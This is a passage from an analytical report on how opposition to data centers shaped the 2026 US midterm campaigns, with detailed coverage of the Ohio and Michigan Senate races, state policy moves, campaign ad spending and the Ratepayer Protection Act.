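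When a reporter asked Trump whether his support for data centers could hurt Republicans in November, he replied that the companies would work to make communities "happy" about construction, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). With five weeks left before the election, few communities could have seen any of this money before they voted. The companies were also poorly placed to reassure people, since 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken ten days earlier worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

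### Halts, laws and bills

Republicans had to deal with the data center issue in their own states. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026), published on 12 October, describes a widening divide between the Trump administration and Republicans running in the states. It cites Cleanview Research's finding that 75% of the data centers being built, and 80% of those in planning, were in predominantly Republican states. These percentages don't account for the size of the data centers and depend on which states are classed as Republican, but they help explain the party's difficulty. In much of the country where companies were building, Republican officials had welcomed the projects, and their opponents had recordings of them doing so.

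Texas is the clearest case. In November 2025, when Google announced a $40 billion investment, Governor Greg Abbott called the state "the epicenter of AI development". In July 2026 he joined Trump's expanded Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Weigel (2026), in *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers*, counted 23 governors who had signed it, all of them Republicans. (No Democrats had, partly because nobody had asked them. Spokespeople for the Democratic governors of Wisconsin and Pennsylvania told Weigel that the White House had never contacted them about it.)

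On 3 August, Abbott announced a state audit of data centers seeking to connect to the Texas grid. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the audit effectively paused new approvals, because projects must pass it before proceeding. The pause affected companies immediately. Abbott also directed regulators to stop data centers from taking water that communities needed or power that the grid needed.

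Abbott also proposed repealing a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year and restricting construction in rural areas, but he planned to take these proposals to the legislature in 2027. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said he could have called a special session at once if he were serious. She also said the pause would end on 4 November, the day after the election.

It is debatable whether Abbott was breaking with Trump. The Daily Wire presented the audit as an application of the pledge, since both aimed to make data centers cover their own costs. But the pledge was voluntary, while companies need the state's approval to connect to the Texas grid. Abbott was also under pressure from his own party. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the critics of data centers in rural Texas included Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner. Critics said many other Republicans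 were keeping quiet because they were afraid to oppose the governor and the party.

In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026) reported that Florida Republicans were already split between new state restrictions and the lighter, uniform federal rules that the White House wanted. In May, Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law that lets communities reject data centers and aims to stop developers from passing their costs on to consumers. Unlike Abbott's pause, the law will remain in force after the election unless the legislature changes it.

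Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican in one of the most contested House districts, campaigned on 18 August with the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, who called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect". The next day Barrett began airing an ad in which he claimed to have "stood up to my own party" by voting against giving tax money to data centers. He also introduced a bill in Congress to preserve local control over them. Towns and counties already decide many of the permits, so the bill's main effect would presumably be to stop Washington from overriding them later. It would not by itself halt any project.

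Barrett's Democratic opponent, William Lawrence, had won the nomination on a message against data centers and supported a moratorium. Lawrence called Barrett's ad "outrageous" and told reporters that no other issue in the district stirred such strong feelings.

The publication of the NRSC memo cannot have caused most of these changes. DeSantis signed the Florida law three months earlier, Abbott announced his audit two weeks earlier, and Barrett's ad began airing the same day. Republicans in these states were probably responding to the same public anger that had alarmed the committee.

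### What other Republican candidates promised

Other Republicans changed their positions as candidates but had not yet taken official action. The table lists five of them, based on reports by Weigel, Elliott, The Jerusalem Post and The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| Candidate | Office sought | Earlier position | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Paxton | US Senate, Texas | Voted in 2013 for a tax incentive that later drew many data centers | Block data centers that could use Chinese technology; hold them responsible for AI that harms children's safety |
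| Byron Donalds | Governor, Florida | Mocked opponents and said there would be no bans | "Protect" the state from data centers that raise utility rates |
| Vivek Ramaswamy | Governor, Ohio | Wanted friendlier rules for building them | Halt construction unless communities get tax breaks and environmental protections |
| Stacy Garrity | Governor, Pennsylvania | Said the state should welcome more of them | Temporary moratorium |
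| Tom Tiffany | Governor, Wisconsin | Called them "exciting new technology" | Repeal their tax incentives |

Ramaswamy and Garrity made the most far-reaching promises. Ramaswamy said he would use an executive order, so voters would be able to check soon after he took office whether he had kept his promise. Paxton was running for the Senate, where he would have no say over individual permits.

In February, commissioners in Hood County asked Paxton, as Texas attorney general, for an opinion on whether they could legally pause data center development. He still had not answered half a year later, according to his office's website. A legal opinion either way would have been more useful to the county than the plan his campaign released on 24 August. He did endorse Abbott's pause. His Democratic opponent, James Talarico, accused him of changing course only because he feared losing the election over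 his ties to data center companies. Paxton's campaign replied that Talarico, as a state legislator, had voted for a tax incentive for large data centers in 2023.

Donalds is harder to classify. He had some reservations about data centers before his primary. In February he told a college audience that Florida should avoid what happened in northern Virginia, where a data center could stand across from someone's front door. His ad against data centers also presented him as aligned with Trump by promising a "ratepayer protection plan" like the White House's pledge. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he told voters at an August event that he did not want a data center near their homes or his own, while also defending AI as important to the country's future. His Democratic opponent, David Jolly, wanted a moratorium.

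Most of the Republicans who changed course wanted data centers to pay for their own power, lose their tax breaks or get local consent. Having data centers pay for their own power was already White House policy, at least as a voluntary commitment. A Republican could therefore run against data centers while disagreeing with Trump more about tone, tax breaks and enforcement than about whether the country should build them.

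A few candidates went further, including Chuck Gray, who won the Republican primary for an open House seat in Wyoming on 18 August after running ads that promised to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban. His win shows that Republican voters in a very conservative state were willing to nominate someone who rejected one of Trump's main economic policies, though it doesn't show that the issue won him the primary.

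### Party advice and the remaining defenders

Party officials did little to hold candidates to the president's position. Natalie Baldassarre, the Republican National Committee's national press secretary, told reporters that the party would advise candidates "to do what's best for them and their communities".

Another Republican official told the Washington Examiner that the White House had its own message, but candidates always had to adapt it to their districts. A party strategist thought no committee could give blanket guidance on such a local question. The strategist cited Barrett and Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania as good examples of members who had used their freedom to differ from the president.

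Elliott observes that Republicans who run against Trump usually do badly. On this issue they had permission from both Trump and the party, so breaking with him hurt them much less than usual. It may also have helped them less, because a voter who wanted to stop data centers could reasonably doubt that a Republican Congress would oppose a Republican president on the subject. Elliott thought Trump's position would make these candidates harder to believe.

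Some prominent Republicans kept defending data centers. Johnson opposed a broad moratorium but accepted that communities had legitimate concerns, and Vance argued that data centers were important to the economy. Weaver, the Ohio consultant, advised candidates to "speak passionately" about defeating China in technology while insisting on protections for neighbors, taxpayers and the environment. Jim Manley, a Democratic strategist, sarcastically urged Republicans to take that approach. Few voters put beating China first in the Rainey Center's May poll, which suggests that Manley understood the electorate better than Weaver did.

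Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, was more critical of the White House. He wanted a "compassionate tone" from it and strict rules instead of voluntary pledges. He thought people wanted politicians to listen, and that if the party ignored them on data centers, they would wonder what else it would ignore. He did not think they were choosing candidates based on support for or opposition to data centers.

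### Democrats who had courted data centers

Data centers were also a difficult issue for some Democrats. In June 2025, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said he was "proud" of a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centers, which he called the largest private investment in the state's history. On 18 August 2026, while running for reelection, he signed an executive order with what he called the strictest guardrails in the country and ended fast-track approval for new data centers.

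Garrity attacked Shapiro for "data centers in our backyards", and he ran an ad calling her the "number one fan of data centers". Both had praised the industry, but each now accused the other of being too close to it. Shapiro could afford far more airtime.

In Wisconsin, Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor, attacked his Democratic opponent, David Crowley, over data centers. Crowley had said in 2025 that he supported making the state an "AI and data hub", and Tiffany nicknamed him "Data Center David". Some of the people sharing Tiffany's posts were progressives who had preferred Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist whom Crowley beat in the primary. Yet Weigel found only minor policy differences between the two nominees. Both wanted communities to have a say and data centers to pay for their electricity.

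Weigel suggests that each party was turning populist only in states where it hoped to take back power. This fits Pennsylvania and Florida, where the challenging party's nominee wanted a moratorium and the governing party's nominee did not. It fits New York less well, because Governor Kathy Hochul was already in office when she ordered the moratorium, and it does not fit Abbott's pause either. Governors had more power to stop construction than challengers did, and by August some were using it.

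### Campaign advertising

From January to August 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate. The number of these ads rose from a handful in January to 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. The figures come from an analysis by the public broadcaster NPR of records from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads, reported in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

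Spending for the two parties' candidates was almost equal, at just over $22 million for Republicans and just over $21 million for Democrats. But more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where much of the advertising attacked another Republican. Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones lost the June runoff for the Republican nomination for governor to Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire. Six of the nine ads that mentioned data centers in that race urged voters to reject Jones, and some cited data centers as an example of his alleged corruption.

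Georgia accounted for about 30% of all the spending. Based on these figures, Republicans spent at most about $11 million outside Georgia, and Democrats spent at least $18 million. Democrats also ran nearly twice as many different ads, 127 to 67. Candidates from both parties criticized data centers on air before September, but Democrats did so considerably more outside Georgia.

Most of the money, about $32 million, went to races for governor, compared with $8 million for House races and about $5.3 million for Senate races. Governors have more influence over construction than members of Congress do, so this is roughly the split one would expect for an issue about permits and electricity rates, though the Ohio Senate race was an exception.

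These totals overstate how much advertising was about data centers, because they include the full cost of any ad that mentioned them. One group spent $634,795 on an ad for Crowley that promised, in a single sentence, lower costs, affordable housing and an end to data centers pushing up energy bills. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) reported a much smaller AdImpact figure on 3 September, of 15,000 television airings costing $7.6 million. That count probably used a stricter definition.

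Spending then grew quickly, reaching $173 million by 31 October (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). This is almost four times NPR's figure for the first eight months, though the two counts may have followed different rules. It was about 1.5% of all political advertising, which AdImpact had put at $11.21 billion a few days earlier (Katz, 2026, *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $11.21 Billion*). The final total for all that advertising passed $12 billion (Greenwood, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*).

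The ads were mostly about money. NPR found that both parties made largely the same argument, that data centers received too many tax breaks, drove up electricity bills and needed stricter control. Donalds's supporters spent more than $2.5 million on an ad about utility rates, and Brown's supporters attacked tax breaks and electric bills. Strategists in both parties also heard voters worry about water and farmland, but those concerns were less prominent in the ads NPR quoted. None of those ads mentioned jobs lost to AI or children's use of chatbots.

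NPR counted only ads that mentioned data centers, so it would have missed any that criticized chatbots or job losses without mentioning data centers. Some candidates did raise AI itself, as Paxton did in the children's safety part of his plan. Hinojosa's ad featured a chatbot, but its complaint was about electric bills. Someone asks the chatbot, "Why is my electric bill going up?", and it blames Abbott and data centers.

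Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, thought data centers had come to stand for everything people disliked about AI and technology companies. If so, a candidate's ad about power bills could appeal to people who feared AI as well as to people who just wanted cheaper electricity, without mentioning chatbots or automation.

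## The Ohio Senate campaign

Ohio's Senate race was one of the few with heavy spending on ads that mentioned data centers (MPR News, 2026). Jon Husted, the Republican senator, had never won an election for the seat. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, had represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years before losing to the Republican Bernie Moreno in 2024. Brown argued that Husted had brought data centers to Ohio at the public's expense. Much of that was true, but Brown overstated some specific claims and had once welcomed data centers himself.

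### A toss-up before the first ad

The race was already close before either candidate advertised about data centers. On 11 June, Kondik and Coleman's *The Senate* changed Ohio's rating at Sabato's Crystal Ball to a toss-up, about a month before Brown's first ad on the subject and ten weeks before the Republican committee's memo to AI companies became public.

The National Memo's *'Sabato's Crystal Ball': Odds Of Flipping Senate Blue Keep Getting Better* quotes the newsletter's argument that Brown had come reasonably close in 2024 (he lost by 3.6 points) even though Trump carried Ohio by double digits. The newsletter argued that if Brown could do that in a bad year for Democrats, he had a reasonable chance in a much better one. It said Husted would probably win in most years against most opponents, but that he faced an unusual opponent in what might be an unusual year.

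News From The States also noted that Brown had won statewide elections, that Husted held his seat by appointment, and that the president's party usually does badly in midterms. It did not list data centers among the reasons for the change. Anyone who credits data centers with making Ohio competitive has to explain why two experienced forecasters considered it competitive in early June.

### Husted's record in state office

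Husted was lieutenant governor from January 2019 to January 2025. A month after he took office, Google announced plans to spend $600 million on a data center in New Albany, near Columbus, its first big one in the state. Husted called this "great news for our state" in a press release. Sivaraman reports in *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* that the deal came with a 15-year sales tax break worth $43.5 million. Husted later promoted a $7.8 billion investment by Amazon in 2023 and another $2.3 billion from Google in 2024.

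Ohio was already giving companies generous terms before then. In 2011, the legislature exempted equipment for large data centers from sales tax, and few people noticed. Amazon received $81 million in state tax incentives for a site in Hilliard in 2014, and Meta received a 40-year tax break worth $37 million in 2017. Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026) explains that the 2017 state budget also made it slightly easier for companies to qualify for the exemption. Husted was Ohio's secretary of state throughout this period, a job that mainly involves running elections and carries no vote in the legislature.

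The exemption became expensive once companies started building for AI. State officials expected it to cost $135 million in 2025, but it cost $1.6 billion, the news site Signal Ohio reported. Republican legislators voted to end it that summer, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. Husted had left for Washington in January and had no formal part in either decision. But much of the money probably went to projects he had promoted, such as Google's, which by then had spread from New Albany to Columbus and Lancaster.

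Husted also took part in the White House's attempt to calm the public. On 4 March 2026, when technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, he joined Trump for a roundtable about energy costs near new data centers. His campaign spokesperson, Amy Natoce, later told Signal Ohio that Trump had signed "an executive order requiring data center companies to fund their own power". That was wrong, because the pledge is voluntary. *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026), published by his Senate office, describes it more accurately as a commitment by the companies.

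### Brown's advertisements

Brown took up the issue late. In early June, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was unaware of the effort to put a data center ban on Ohio's ballot, and said only that investors should pay for the electricity. Later that month, he told Spectrum News that Ohio should end its tax breaks. *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (Cama, 2026) reported on 14 July that his first television ad on data centers had come out in the past week. *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) reported two more on 20 July. By mid-August, he had spent millions of dollars on the summer campaign, according to Axios.

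The first ad called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The narrator accused him of having "cut sweetheart tax deals" and fast-tracked approvals while residents' electricity bills soared, and asked who he was really working for. The ad proposed no alternative policy, but another of Brown's July ads promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an August ad called data centers "a total scam" and blamed one of Ohio's Republican senators for their spread.

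"The face of data centers" is a fair description of Husted, who spent six years welcoming them in press releases and at groundbreakings. The charge about tax deals is partly fair. He supported tax breaks worth tens of millions of dollars for individual projects and strongly backed the statewide exemption. The charge about approvals is vaguer, since local governments and state agencies issue most of the permits and a lieutenant governor's influence on them is hard to trace.

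Brown went further in an August interview, calling Husted "the point man for these 230 or 240 new data centers in Ohio" and accusing him of pushing the legislature to give $2.5 billion in tax subsidies, according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). The total is plausible, since the exemption cost $1.6 billion in 2025 alone. But the legislature created the exemption eight years before Husted became lieutenant governor.

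Brown's figure of 230 or 240 data centers is also misleading. ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) cites the state's consumer advocate as saying that Ohio has more than 200 data centers, the fifth most in the country. Brown's figure is therefore close to the state's total, which includes some that date from before Husted's time, such as Amazon's first sites.

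Brown's claims about electricity bills need the most correction. The average bill in Ohio did rise by over 53% in the five years to June 2026, a much steeper rise than in the country as a whole, according to figures from Heatmap and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cited by Sivaraman. But in a statement to Signal Ohio, Brown blamed Husted's data centers for "forcing Ohioans to pay thousands more in higher electric bills".

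If a household's monthly bill rose steadily from $100 to $153 over those five years, it paid an average of $26.50 a month more than at the start, or about $1,600 in total, from all causes. Data centers account for a much smaller share. The PJM market monitor's figures for 2026 imply that they added about $9 a month through capacity charges, and at that rate it would take more than 18 years to reach $2,000. Data centers may also have added to the cost of power lines, but probably not enough to make "thousands" true for an ordinary household.

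### Brown's own record

Brown had said little about data centers during his 32 years in Congress, and his few statements were supportive. In 2010, he secured $2.8 million for a research center in the Dayton area to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015, he issued a press release welcoming Amazon Web Services to New Albany. Sivaraman found no other public statement by Brown on the subject from those years. Republicans brought up the 2015 release after the attacks began.

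Brown welcomed one company a decade earlier, when data centers used far less power and few people objected to them, while Husted was still promoting them in 2024. But nothing in Brown's record suggests that he anticipated the problem. He started criticizing the tax exemption in June 2026, a year after Republican state legislators voted to abolish it.

Attacking data centers was also risky for Brown, because construction unions favor them. Dorsey Hager, who leads the council of building trades unions in the Columbus area, estimated in May that data centers provided at least 40% of members' work hours. The Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council had endorsed Brown in March. The Cleveland Building Trades Council endorsed Husted, and ACT Ohio, a political organization for the state's building trades, was neutral in the Senate race when the first ad appeared.

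David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati who once wrote speeches for a Democratic governor, thought Brown had made a rare break with labor because attacking data centers would win votes. Niven also argued that unions had lost influence over Democrats by moving closer to Republicans or failing to deliver their members' votes. Brown limited the damage with labor by not endorsing a moratorium and by not answering when Sivaraman asked for his reaction to the conditional one proposed by the Democratic nominee for governor.

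### Two similar platforms

By August, Husted had given up much of his earlier position. He said the state should stop awarding the sales tax break and that data center companies had "earned that backlash" by failing to explain the benefits or offer local communities enough, such as paying their energy bills. But he still defended data centers. "If you're connected to a wire, you're using the data center," he told a conservative podcast on 22 July, adding that "we are the problem."

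Husted denied that he had changed. He told Spectrum News that he had always held the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes, and he pointed to his efforts to make them hire locally. The property tax claim is doubtful for the state as a whole. WYSU's *DeWine* (2026) reports that a bill to cap local tax abatements for data centers at 50% failed in the legislature in June. There would have been little reason for a cap if every community already collected most of the tax.

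The two candidates now agreed on most data center policy. Both wanted data centers to pay for their own electricity, opposed new state tax breaks, and thought local communities should decide whether to accept a project. Neither supported a general halt, although a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Voters who cared about the issue were mostly choosing which candidate to believe, and Husted's years of promoting data centers gave Brown a clear advantage in credibility.

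This frustrated people campaigning for a ban. Austin Baurichter, a lawyer and volunteer for Conserve Ohio, was helping to collect signatures to put a moratorium on the 2027 ballot. He compared both candidates' promises to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. He estimated that about 65% of the group's members were conservatives or had voted for Trump in 2024, so many of them were voters Brown would normally have had little hope of winning. Baurichter thought "any reasonable person" against data centers would vote for the lesser of two evils, but he objected to having to choose that way.

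Data centers also brought together people of differing politics outside Conserve Ohio. Before a meeting about a data center in Ashville, south of Columbus, an environmental advocate, a longtime anti-vaccine lobbyist and an "election integrity" activist all told Signal Ohio to expect a lively event. At a packed hearing in Millersport about a gas-fired power plant for a data center, residents groaned when union leaders from Columbus praised the jobs. In August, OpenAI confirmed that it was behind the state's largest project, a planned data center in Piketon, in southern Ohio. Sivaraman puts its capacity at 10 gigawatts, nearly ten times New Carlisle's, and the price of the gas plant that would power it at $33.3 billion.

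### What Husted's bill would have done

Husted's main reply to Brown was the U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), which he introduced on 16 July, within about ten days of Brown's first ad. The ad may have affected the timing, but the idea was older. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, led the House version, and a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) is dated 30 June.

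The bill would have amended a 1978 law under which Congress can make state regulators consider a standard for electric utilities without making them adopt it. In the U.S. Senate text, the new standard has two main parts:

- A utility's rates for a large data center must recover the full additional cost of any power plants, transmission lines or local equipment needed to serve it, even if the data center later closes or cancels its contract.
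- Before the utility builds any of this, the data center must contribute money or provide a financial guarantee to cover the cost.

In the earlier example, the data center would pay the whole $400 million a year that its equipment adds to the utility's costs, and the rate for everyone else would not rise to 11.7 cents. This standard is strict, and it also covers the case that worries regulators most, in which a utility builds for a customer who then leaves.

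But the bill would have applied the standard to few data centers, if any. It covered only sites with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts that requested or signed a power contract after the bill became law. State regulators would have had one year to start considering the standard and two years to decide, and could have rejected it. A state could have skipped the process for any utility if it had already adopted or formally considered a comparable standard. In 2025, Ohio's regulators had allowed AEP Ohio, a major utility, to treat data centers differently, so the bill might have changed nothing for that company's customers.

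The bill also did not change PJM's capacity auctions, the clearest way data centers had raised prices in Ohio. Sivaraman reports that several experts thought federal legislation would do little to lower electricity bills, because state commissions and regional grid operators have most of the power to do so. One of them, Joshua Basseches of Case Western Reserve University, expected legal fights over state and federal authority if the bill passed, though he found the agreement between the parties encouraging.

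On the Senate floor, Husted called the bill "the only path that we can take today that will lower electricity prices". Nothing in the bill would have lowered prices. At best, some states would have adopted the standard by late 2028 and avoided part of a future increase. But some press coverage was generous to him. The Daily Beast's *GOP Panics Over New Threat That Could Sink MAGA Senator* (2026) said the bill would require data center companies to pay for the power they use.

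### The votes in Congress

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its version unanimously in July, even though some Democrats thought it was too weak. Representative Paul Tonko of New York said "we are not doing what this moment demands of us", according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The full House passed the bill on 16 September by 417 to 3.

The next day, Husted asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected and asked the Senate to take up his own bill, but Moreno objected to that. Heinrich's bill would require data centers and other very large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees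 interstate transmission, would write the rules.

Husted's argument that day resembled the White House's. He warned that if people believed every new data center would raise their bills, communities would reject projects, construction would slow and "China will gain ground". He was arguing for protecting ratepayers so that more data centers could be built, which was not what Ohioans who wanted fewer of them were asking for.

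Republican leaders scheduled another vote on whether to begin debating the bill for 30 September, just before senators left to campaign. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports a result of 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 required. The four Democrats in favor were Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. The Senate has 53 Republicans, so all of them voted yes.

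Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and a "fraud", and said Democrats wanted a legal requirement. John Thune, the Republican leader, thought the House vote showed that Democrats' only reason for opposing the bill was to deny Republicans a win in an election year. Both had a point, since the bill's text was weak but nearly every House Democrat had voted for it two weeks earlier. Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reported that Democrats opposed the bill both because it did not go far enough and because they knew passing it could help Husted.

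"You all know this is the only game in town," Husted told reporters. He wanted a law before the election to show voters whose side he was on. After the defeat, he could blame Democrats for blocking a bill about electricity costs, but this message was much more complicated than Brown's because voters would have needed to follow a procedural vote in Washington to give him credit.

### The governor's race

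The candidates for governor went further than the candidates for senator. In July, the Democrat, Amy Acton, proposed a "conditional moratorium", under which Ohio would refuse new data centers that did not meet requirements on costs, union labor, transparency and the environment. Her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had called data centers coming to Ohio "a good thing" in a March 2025 video. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he proposed a halt until the legislature passed a law protecting residents, and wanted companies to pay the power bills of people living nearby. He also said that Ohioans raised data centers with him more than any other concern except property taxes. The winner would have power over the issue. The next governor would appoint all five members of the commission that regulates Ohio's utilities, as well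 as board members at JobsOhio, which offers incentives to companies (WYSU, 2026). DeWine had frozen new state tax breaks until he left office, so his successor would have to decide whether to restore them.

### The polls and the last weeks

A Fox News poll in August had Brown ahead of Husted by 53% to 45%, and Signal Ohio noted that another recent Fox poll had the same 8-point lead. In a poll of 1,000 voters, the margin of error on such a lead is about 6 points, so the two results together are good evidence that Brown was ahead. Only 2% of respondents in the August poll were undecided or preferred someone else, so Husted needed to win over people who had already chosen Brown.

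The Republican committee's August memo described a dead heat, which would have been a swing of nearly 4 points to Brown since 2024. The Fox result would have been a swing of nearly 12. Some of either swing would have come from the better year for Democrats that the Crystal Ball had expected in June, and these polls cannot separate that part from the effect of Brown's ads. The Bowling Green finding on a moratorium cannot do so either, because it measures voters' opinion of a moratorium rather than how important the issue is to them.

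Husted was not running ads about data centers when MPR News examined the race in early September. One of his attack ads instead called his opponent "Senator" Sherrod Brown and stressed Brown's 32 years in Washington. Signal Ohio thought this might lead some viewers to believe that Brown was the incumbent, a misconception it had found to be common. That mistake would help Husted with voters who wanted to punish the incumbent for the cost of living, but the ad did not answer the charge that he had brought the data centers.

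Inside Elections still rated the race a toss-up in mid-September, despite Brown's lead in the Fox polls. By the end of the month, Husted topped CQ Roll Call's list of the most vulnerable senators. On 19 October, two weeks before the vote, Gearino (2026) reported in *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* that data centers, which candidates had barely noticed a year earlier, had become a major issue in a contest that could decide control of Congress.

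## The Michigan Senate campaign

Neither Senate nominee in Michigan had a record of courting data centers like Jon Husted's. Most of the officials who had courted them there were Democrats, led by Governor Gretchen Whitmer, whose endorsed candidate lost the Democratic Senate primary. Democrats needed to keep the seat, which was open because Senator Gary Peters had decided to retire. Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, called the general election a toss-up.

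The Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, is a former FBI agent who spent 14 years in the House of Representatives. He ran for the state's other Senate seat in 2024 and lost by just over 19,000 votes, with about 123,000 fewer votes than Trump received there. The Democratic nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, had led the health departments of Detroit and Wayne County but had never held elected office.

### The Saline Township project

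The state's best-known data center project is in Saline Township, a rural area near Ann Arbor. Related Digital, a division of the real estate firm Related Companies, is developing it, and OpenAI and Oracle broke ground there in late spring 2026. Bridge Michigan puts the cost at $56 billion. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from El-Sayed's campaign, Abdul for Senate, quotes the news outlet The Lever describing a 1.6-million-square-foot data center worth $16 billion. That figure probably excludes the cost of the computers.

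Gander Newsroom (2026) reported that the site would use 1.4 gigawatts, about a third more than New Carlisle could draw in November. That 1.4 gigawatts is about 25% of the current load of DTE, the utility that will supply the site, or roughly what 1.1 million homes use, according to the public broadcaster WKAR (2026).

Much of the anger was about how officials had approved the project. In December 2025, the state's utility regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, used a fast-track process to approve DTE's contract with the developers. Cwiek (2025) reported that Attorney General Dana Nessel, a Democrat, thought the commission should have put the contract through its standard public review. The commissioners replied that its conditions would keep other customers from paying any added energy costs.

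People elsewhere in the state objected to where companies wanted to build. Commenting on Project Flex, an approved 1.8-million-square-foot campus, one resident told Michigan Public (2026) that data centers should be miles from residential areas and have no "discernible impact" on the community. Companies proposed at least 16 projects in Michigan in the year to January 2026. In late February, WKAR confirmed that at least 25 communities had moratoriums in force.

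A poll by the Detroit Regional Chamber, a business group, found that Michigan voters wanted data centers regulated and wanted protection from higher electricity rates. They opposed tax incentives and the nondisclosure agreements that keep local officials from discussing a project. They saw no connection between data centers and their own phones and computers, so Husted's argument that anyone "connected to a wire" was using a data center would probably have failed in Michigan too.

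Complaints that data centers were raising electricity bills were less justified in Michigan than in Ohio, because most of Michigan, including Saline, is outside PJM, the grid whose capacity auctions had raised prices in Ohio. The Saline project, which Cwiek calls Michigan's first hyperscale data center, was still under construction when people voted. Data centers in Michigan had probably added little to bills by then, though El-Sayed spoke of a data center boom "while Michiganders watch their utility bills soar".

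Later bills gave more reason to worry, since a single customer was about to increase DTE's load by a quarter. Many voters may not have made this distinction. Roll Call's *Data center anxiety plays out in Senate campaign debates* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey that found 50% of US adults thought data centers were "mostly bad" for home energy costs in July and August, up from 38% in January.

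### The tax breaks and the Democrats who backed them

Michigan passed its data center tax breaks in 2024, when Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature. The main benefit is an exemption from sales tax. Whitmer signed the tax breaks into law, arguing that data centers would create jobs and that clean energy would save residents money. The Manchester Mirror's *Would tax break for MI data centers bring economic boon* (2024) reported during the debate that a typical data center employs no more than a few dozen people once it is running. Republican state senator Ed McBroom had a "hard time understanding" why the state should help an industry that was "already seemingly so strong".

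By 2026, some lawmakers wanted to repeal the tax breaks. In June, Democrats in the state Senate proposed rules that would cap water use, limit nondisclosure agreements and make data centers pay up front for at least 20 years of power costs, according to Michigan Public's *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate* (2026). Governor Whitmer took a milder approach in July, asking developers to sign a pledge to pay for electricity upgrades and avoid harming water supplies. Like the White House's pledge, it was voluntary.

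Data centers also became an issue for Jocelyn Benson, the Democrat running for governor. Schuster (2026) reported in *Jocelyn Benson* that she wanted to talk about the cost of living, but voters kept asking about her husband's job at a company trying to bring a massive data center to the state. Benson answered that nobody in her family was profiting from data centers.

A Republican could therefore have campaigned against the Democrats in state government for bringing in data centers, much as Sherrod Brown campaigned against Husted. How well that would have worked in the Senate race depended on whom the Democrats nominated.

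### The Democratic primary

Three Democrats debated on Mackinac Island on 28 May, and data centers were one of the two main subjects, according to Solis (2026) in *Democratic U.S. Senate candidates spar over AI data centers, AIPAC funding*. None of the three supported a moratorium when Planet Detroit (2026) asked them. All wanted to protect households from the costs, but they disagreed over the tax breaks and how welcome data centers should be.

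El-Sayed had been campaigning on the issue the longest. In January he published "terms of engagement" that would require data centers to recycle their cooling water and sign binding agreements to pay for local improvements, with penalties for breaking them. Utilities could not use the new demand to get around the state's clean energy laws. He said federal legislation was necessary because large technology companies were targeting small townships. At a debate in July he added that all labor must be union, that companies must put the money for local benefits in escrow, and that officials should be able to shut down any data center that broke the terms. He also wanted to ban state and local tax breaks.

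Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, had supported the 2024 tax breaks, and El-Sayed attacked her for it in the May debate. Her plan, "Data Centers Done Right", had a lot in common with his. When she published it in March, Gander Newsroom (2026) judged it more detailed than his because it included a community reinvestment fund and specifically required union labor, which El-Sayed's written plan did not. McMorrow also proposed a "token tax" on commercial use of AI to pay for apprenticeships.

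Haley Stevens, a member of the US House, was the most favorable to data centers. She wanted them in Michigan, arguing that the country had to compete with China, but thought companies should pay their own utility bills. She had introduced a bill to take federal money away from privately owned utilities that raised rates twice within a year. If the second increase came later but within three years, the utility would have to cut executive pay by twice the percentage of the increase. Michigan utilities already had to wait at least 12 months between rate requests, so only the pay rule would have made much difference there.

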